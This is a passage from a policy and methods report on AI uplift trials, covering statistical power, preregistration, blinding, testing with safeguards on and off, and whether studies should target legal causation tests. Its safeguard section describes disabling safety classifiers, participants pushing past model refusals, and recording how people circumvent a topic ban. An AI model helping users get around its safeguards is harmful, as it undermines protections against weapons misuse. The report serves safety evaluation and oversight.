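The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the assumed rates are correct. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.01. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group.

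That is enough to show that the model helps, but not that it more than doubles the success rate, the level that matters for the "more likely than not" standard. The ratio in the table is exactly 2, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.3. To show that the true ratio exceeds 2, the whole interval has to lie above 2. With 200 people per group and 10% succeeding on web search, at least 32% would have to succeed with the model. For an 80% chance of getting that result, the true success rate with the model would have to be about 38%, a ratio of 3.8.

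The study would need more participants to confirm smaller ratios, about 540 per group for a true ratio of 3 and about 1,900 per group for a true ratio of 2.5. If the true ratio is exactly 2, no number of participants would be enough.

The calculation also depends on guessing the success rates correctly. Hong and colleagues planned for much higher rates than they found. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed also guessed too high, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. If the rates in the bicycle study were 5% and 10%, detecting the same doubling would take about 435 people per group. A pilot with web search alone would be a cheap way to estimate the success rate without a model.

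Researchers disagree about which mistakes to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. That raises the required sample size from 200 to about 335. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% threshold but want 95% power, which requires about 325, because they consider it worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. Meeting both standards requires about 500. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions about safeguards, but a false alarm is more serious in a lawsuit, since a company could have to pay for harm it did not cause.

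The Los Alamos paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, rejects this kind of planning altogether. It argues that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies because nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. The team prefers close description, which is probably the best evidence of tailoring and troubleshooting. But a court eventually has to answer yes or no, and observing five people in detail cannot show how often a model makes the difference.

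### Why a small null result proves little

Suppose the researcher can afford only 50 people per group, and 5 succeed with web search and 10 with the model. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 5.4. The researcher would report no significant uplift. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, about seven in ten studies of this size would find no significant difference.

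A result that is not significant is one that chance could plausibly explain. It does not show that the help was immaterial, meaning too small to matter. To support a claim that help was immaterial, the researcher needs an equivalence test of the kind Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, with the limit set in advance.

This would be hard to do even with the full-sized study. If 20 of 200 people succeeded in each group, the ratio of success rates would be 1, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.8. That would rule out a doubling but not a ratio of 1.5, which a court could regard as a material contribution under the state laws.

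### Rules to fix in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher registers a dated plan that specifies one main outcome, a working bicycle, and one main comparison, the tested model against web search. Without it, a researcher with four comparisons and several outcomes could report whichever result looked best. Four independent comparisons at the 5% level have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one false positive.

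The plan also states what each result will mean, as Amazon did with its rule for material uplift. For example, the researcher could commit to concluding that the model made the task easier if the interval for success or time excludes zero effect. The whole interval for the ratio would have to lie above 2 before the researcher concluded that those who succeeded would probably have failed without the model. No court has adopted these thresholds. Setting them in advance prevents the researcher, or a company paying for the study, from choosing them to suit the data.

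Researchers sometimes have to change a study's plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one laboratory task after their trial had ended, to reflect constraints of the experiment. They did so before anyone analyzing the data knew which participants had used models, which removes most of the suspicion that the change was made to favor a particular result. For changes to a study's main outcome, the guidelines go further and ask researchers to report the result under both the old and the new definition.

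The mechanics who grade the bicycles should not know which tools each participant used. In the laboratory trial, two staff members who took no part in grading collected the samples and mixed the groups together before assessment. The bicycle study could do the same with numbered tags. Two mechanics should grade each bicycle independently, and the researcher should report how often they agree. The people coding the transcripts will see that a participant used a chatbot, but they do not need to know whether the repair worked.

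### Testing with safeguards on and off

Published trials differ in whether they left the models' safeguards on. The laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off. In the hacking trial, the safeguards were on, and half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-ups.

Questions about bicycles never trigger safeguards against weapons, so switching those safeguards off would change nothing in this study. The researcher could instead ask the developer to make gear repair a forbidden subject, using the same kinds of filters and training it uses for weapons. The last group of 200 people would use this restricted version, and the main group would use the model without the restriction.

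The unrestricted result shows what people could do if the safeguards failed, which bears on what the company should have foreseen. The restricted result is closer to what a customer gets, so it is more relevant to a lawsuit over a product already on sale. The difference between the two measures how much the safeguards reduce the model's help, and a company could offer a large difference as evidence of reasonable care. But the ban on gear repair might be easier or harder to get around than a real safeguard, so the researcher should also record how participants got past it.

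### What to disclose

The guidelines include a template for stating a result. For this study, it would read roughly as follows: among adults new to bicycle repair, access to model A raised the success rate by 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 17), compared with web search without AI, over six hours. Any wider claim needs more evidence. Either side in a lawsuit would find it hard to stretch such a statement, because it specifies the people, the baseline and the period.

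The researcher should also publish:

- the exact version of each model and the settings and safeguards in force;
- how many people dropped out, and how many in the web-search group used AI anyway;
- every planned outcome, including the disappointing ones;
- the effects that the study was too small to detect;
- who paid, and who could influence the design or block publication.

A study's funding matters because AI companies have an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say that the funders had no authority over the design. The disclosure lets readers, or an opposing lawyer, judge the risk of bias.

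Unlike a bicycle study, a weapons study could not publish everything. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep confidential registers and review study plans before data collection. A judge or auditor could then confirm, without making the dangerous details public, that a company had fixed its threshold in advance.

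### From the stand-in to the real task

Even if the researcher runs the study well, it measures only help with bicycles, a safe task. Applying its result to a weapon requires showing that uplift on the safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as the expertise, tools and time it requires, and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, at which one task's uplift accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other's. That is too weak a relationship for a court to rely on. A stricter version would repeat the design on several harmless tasks, some much closer than bicycle repair to an attacker's work, and measure how quickly the predictions become less accurate as the tasks become less alike.

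Image-abuse researchers have the same problem, because they cannot lawfully produce the material they want to detect. They use substitutes, such as adult nudity in place of images of children, but Mai and colleagues warn that good results on substitutes may not hold for the illegal material. The Crime and Policing Act lets the government authorize organizations to test whether AI systems can produce illegal images, so an authorized team might be able to check this by comparing the substitutes with actual illegal images. The scheme is not yet operating, and the United States has no equivalent.

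Legal permission would be less useful for research on weapons. Even an authorized team could not let 200 novices try to make a pathogen, so experts would have to judge what the results of a safe task imply about the dangerous one.

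## Should uplift evaluations be designed to fit legal standards?

Researchers should design uplift evaluations to estimate danger and then report a few extra numbers that courts and regulators can use. If they built a study around one legal test, they would learn less about the danger, and the study might be out of date by the time anyone needed it.

Few writers have argued this question directly, but Mai and colleagues start from written standards and look for measurements to fit them, as does *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Arguments below without a named author are this report's own.

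### Laws that leave the measuring to others

California's legislature declared in the findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that the public needs "standardized, and objective reporting" from developers. But the law contains no method for measuring whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the law's definitions, which only determine which models and companies the law covers. The definition of catastrophic risk is not one of the three, so "materially contribute" may go unexplained until a judge has to interpret it.

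Companies have not filled the gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. A company may do better in practice than its framework suggests, but outsiders can't check whether it has kept a commitment that isn't measurable.

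So there is a case for researchers to give the legal words a meaning. They can do this without deciding how large a contribution is "material". That decision determines how much risk the public should bear, and researchers have no authority to make it. A researcher can report that a model raised the success rate from 10% to 13% and leave legislators or judges to decide whether three percentage points is material. Mai and colleagues take this approach when they say that they aim to find the technical work that would make the laws usable, not to comment on the legal choices.

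That answer works, but it supports only reporting numbers that a court could use, which is a much smaller change than designing the study around a legal threshold.

SB 53 also gives researchers a way to influence the law without interpreting it. Large developers must describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If researchers agreed on a standard for uplift studies, each large developer would have to address it publicly.

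### Would legal definitions make studies comparable?

AI organizations do not agree on what uplift is. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. Anthropic uses it for weapons risks but has not defined it methodologically. OpenAI rarely uses it, and has applied it to improvements between model versions, which may not involve human users. The paper concludes that policymakers cannot combine findings from studies that differ this much.

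Lawyers also disagree about what legal terms mean, so those terms don't provide a ready-made common vocabulary. For example, "substantial" has a different meaning under the six *Halberstam* factors than at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

Using the same term for results that were measured differently can also do harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials. It recommends separate measurements of information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. If evaluators reported that a model "materially contributed" in both a plan-writing trial and a laboratory trial, readers would be more tempted to compare two results that have little in common.

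A supporter of fitting evaluations to legal standards could reply that the public-information exception in the state laws defines at least part of the baseline, so every study could include a group with web search and no AI. Including that group is a good idea, but the rest of the comparability argument supports a common research standard, which could work without any legal content.

### Evidence that fits the dispute

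American federal judges admit expert evidence only if it "fits" an issue in the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Kozinski (1995) applied that rule to experts for families who blamed the drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Most of the experts would say only that the drug was "capable of causing" birth defects. The families had to prove that it had caused their own children's defects, and none of the statistical experts estimated that it more than doubled the risk (a relative risk above 2), so the court excluded the evidence. Kozinski added that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". That goes too far, because the usual formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation, but a lawyer today would still have to address his statement.

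An uplift report could fail in the same way if it gives only the average scores of written plans, because nobody could work out from those averages how likely it is that the model made the difference between success and failure. This is a practical reason to consider what courts would need before collecting the data.

The same opinion also gives a reason not to think too much about legal standards. Kozinski gave great weight to whether an expert's research was independent of the lawsuit. None of the families' experts claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limb defects before being hired to testify. Researchers who have already written up their findings have less room to tailor them to a client, and they have usually had to satisfy funders and reviewers. An opposing lawyer would ask why an uplift study's main outcome matched a legal test so closely.

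Kozinski did allow exceptions for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, whose work is normally used in court. Uplift research may become one of those fields, but it isn't yet. For now, the most credible evidence would come from a study that a company or government institute ran for its own reasons and finished before anyone was hurt, and that happened to record the numbers a court needs.

### What judges know about replaceable help

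Judges have heard defendants argue for more than a century that someone else would have done the same thing. AI companies now include a version of this argument in their safety policies. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

Courts usually reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. When two fires merged and destroyed a property, for example, a defendant responsible for one could be held liable even if the other would have destroyed it alone. Uplift researchers could follow the same principle by always including a baseline in which participants have no access to rival models. Otherwise, a model that gives substantial help could appear to provide no uplift because a rival gives the same help.

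A company deciding whether to withhold a model has to predict what would happen if it did, so it needs to know what its rivals offer. This objection supports using two baselines, one with rival models and one without. The old cases help explain why neither baseline can replace the other.

Cases about general and tailored help are similarly useful. They suggest recording how closely an answer fits a user's plan, which few researchers would otherwise have thought to measure. This is the most convincing of the four arguments for aligning evaluations with legal standards. It supports borrowing lawyers' questions, but it doesn't show that researchers should also adopt their thresholds.

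### One crime and many users

A court judges something that has already happened, usually to identifiable people, while an evaluation estimates what might happen across everyone who uses a model. Lawyers in toxic-injury cases call this the distinction between specific and general causation. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that epidemiology focuses on whether a substance can cause a disease rather than whether it caused one person's illness. A plaintiff has to prove both, as Sanders, Faigman and colleagues point out in *Differential Etiology*, and the available evidence comes from groups. An uplift study also produces evidence about a group.

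Bendectin illustrates how a drug could injure thousands of children without any of their families being able to meet the doubling rule. About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took it, and the court put the normal rate of limb defects at one in a thousand births. Every published study had concluded that the drug does not cause birth defects. But if it had carried a relative risk of 1.3, there would have been 22,750 children with limb defects among 17.5 million births instead of 17,500, an additional 5,250 injured by the drug. Each of the 22,750 families could show only a 23% probability that the drug caused their child's defect, so all of them would lose under the doubling rule.

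Kozinski acknowledged in a footnote that the rule would produce unjust results of this kind. He also described the opposite injustice, in which every family could recover and the company would pay for 17,500 injuries it had not caused. He thought some unfairness was inevitable when the only proof is a probability, and he left the choice to the states.

Now suppose an AI model has 100 million users, and one in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people a year, seriously tries to build a weapon that could kill 100,000 people. Using web search, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, for an average of 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. The model has a relative risk of 1.3, which raises the average to 0.013. The extra 0.003 attacks a year amount to 300 expected deaths a year, though in nearly every year nobody would die.

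If an attack happened, the formula would again give a 23% probability that it would not have happened without the model. The victims could not meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" with this evidence alone, but a regulator with the same figures would have good reason to demand better safeguards.

The table adds two other invented groups of would-be attackers. Each successful attack again kills 100,000 people.

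| Who tries | Number a year | Chance of success with web search | Relative risk with the model | Extra expected deaths a year | Probability of causation by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 300 | 23% |
| Well-equipped groups | 3 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 300 | 9% |
| Beginners with almost no chance | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Ranking these results by relative risk would put the beginners first, although they account for the fewest deaths. The three well-equipped groups add as much danger as the thousand people working alone, even though the model improves the groups' chances by only a tenth. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that states and similar groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that a modest gain can matter more when they combine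 it with specialists and advanced laboratories. It therefore recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user.

Judges have long accepted that regulators can act on weaker evidence than courts require. Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a plaintiff in court must show that the probability is above 50%.

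A supporter of alignment can fairly reply that this objection applies to only one kind of legal test. The phrase in the state AI laws, "foreseeable and material risk", covers future harm from many users at once, so an evaluator could count the 300 expected deaths. The objection is therefore decisive against designing a study around the doubling rule but much weaker against designing one around SB 53, though the evaluator would still need a separate estimate of how many people will try.

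### Intent, conflicting tests and changing law

Most liability rules depend on what the helper knew or wanted, and an uplift study reveals almost nothing about either. That is a good reason never to describe a study's result as "material support" or "aiding". But the study could still be useful to a court, because evidence doesn't have to cover every element of a case. Prosecutors routinely use autopsies in murder trials, for example, even though an autopsy doesn't reveal who wanted the victim dead.

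The legal tests also conflict. Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.3 and an average saving of two hours. That is more than enough help for accomplice law, if someone intended the crime. It might be a material contribution under the state laws, but it falls short of the doubling rule. Under section 2339B, its size doesn't matter because there is no minimum. A researcher who wanted to meet "the legal standard" would have to choose among these tests.

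A possible reply is that the tests conflict mostly over how much help is enough. All of them except the material support statutes would depend on some of the same facts, such as how many people succeeded with and without the model and how long they took. A researcher can report those facts once, and each court can apply its own threshold. It is harder to choose one baseline for all the tests, because the state laws exclude what other AI models offer and some company frameworks include it.

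The law can also change faster than researchers can finish a study. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Mexico's suit against gun makers, limited liability for internet providers in *Cox*, and ended new claims under the Alien Tort Statute in *Cisco*. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit had adopted a test of whether a company's help had a "substantial effect" on a crime, and a researcher might have designed a trial to fit it, but by the summer of 2026 the test no longer mattered for Alien Tort Statute suits.

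However, the Court decided the three cases on the companies' intent, their connection to particular crimes, and whether a statute allowed the claim at all, not on how much the help had improved anyone's chances. A finding of "substantial effect" would have lost most of its meaning after these rulings, while raw results would have remained useful.

### Aiming at the line

If companies know that a relative risk of 2 can count against them in court, they may work to get below 2 and then stop. Suppose a new model triples the chances of success for the thousand people working alone, adding 2,000 expected deaths a year. The company adjusts its filters until the relative risk is 1.9, which lowers the probability of causation to 47%. The model now passes the doubling test, but it still adds 900 expected deaths a year, three times as many as the model with a relative risk of 1.3.

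A company could also get its measured uplift below the legal threshold without making anything safer. It could give the comparison group a rival's chatbot, or recruit participants skilled enough to do well without help. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revised frameworks without clear justification, so it is reasonable to worry that companies would exploit any leeway in a legal threshold.

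Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, whose author is wary of broad liability, still gives some reasons to want a clear line. It considers one compromise in which companies or a standards body would set best practices for managing risk, and any company that followed them would be effectively protected from liability. A company with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance. Under this system, companies would know what they had to do, and smaller ones could plan for it.

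But the essay also accepts that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about costs that extreme. If that is right, a legal threshold is a poor target for the catastrophic risks that most uplift studies concern, since companies would have little reason to do more than meet it.

Supporters of a clear line can rightly add that vague standards such as "significant" uplift are at least as easy to exploit. This is a good argument for numerical thresholds, but not for taking the number from injury law. Regulators or companies could require safeguards at 1.3 for a weapon that might kill 100,000 people and at a much higher figure for a minor harm.

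### Three ways to run the studies

A company could design its study around a single legal test, such as whether the relative risk exceeds 2. The study would be simple, and a judge could easily follow the result. But the company would learn little about small gains among capable groups, and one Supreme Court decision could make the study irrelevant.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos team objects to seeking a yes-or-no answer, and the objection applies to any study of this kind. Regulators may need such an answer if Congress lets the government block a model's release, as the Senate bill would. The team's preference for detailed description still makes sense, because an official making that decision would want to know how the model helps as well as whether it passed.

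A second policy is to run separate studies for safety and for law. Its main advantage is that the legal study could match a particular case. After an attack, researchers could test the version of the model the attacker used, with its safeguards on, and recruit people with skills similar to the attacker's. No general safety study can do this, so a court may sometimes need a separate legal study.

Running two studies before every release, however, would be expensive and confusing. Suppose the model does help, and each study independently has an 80% chance of detecting it. There is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that only one study finds a significant effect. The company would then hold two reports that appeared to contradict each other, and each side in a lawsuit would quote the one it liked. The legal report would also be open to Kozinski's suspicion of research done for litigation.

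The third policy is the best. The company runs one study, designed to estimate danger, and also reports the quantities courts use. Most of these take almost no extra work to report because the researchers already have the data, including how many people in each group tried and how many succeeded, how long each person took, and separate results for each type of user.

The researchers should also explain why they chose the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that there may be no single best task, and recommends that evaluators disclose how they chose theirs and whether they consulted experts. A court could then judge how closely the task resembles the crime. The only expensive addition is a second comparison group, so that the study has one baseline with access to rival models and one without.

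One objection is that lawyers would search a longer report for whichever number suited them. They can do that with any report, though, and it is harder when the researchers named their main result in advance. Another objection is that a company might not want to publish a ratio that victims could use against it. Any honest evaluation raises that worry, and leaving out the counts wouldn't remove it, since victims who sue can usually demand the data.

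The same results can support two different decisions. A National Academies text on scientific evidence notes that people may judge causation differently depending on the consequences of a mistake. When a substance's toxicity is uncertain, caution can favor calling it toxic if the possible harm is much greater than the benefit lost. In an example from Mai and colleagues on image abuse, prosecutors may want to prove that a generator was trained on a particular illegal picture. That would require a test with very few false alarms, which existing tests do not consistently achieve. A website that hosts such generators could use a less certain test to choose which uploads to inspect, because a mistake would waste only some staff time.

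Suppose an uplift study finds a relative risk of 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9. A judge with only this study could not find that the model probably caused an attack. But a company deciding on safeguards for a weapon that could kill 100,000 people should act on the same result, because the model could nearly double an attacker's chances.
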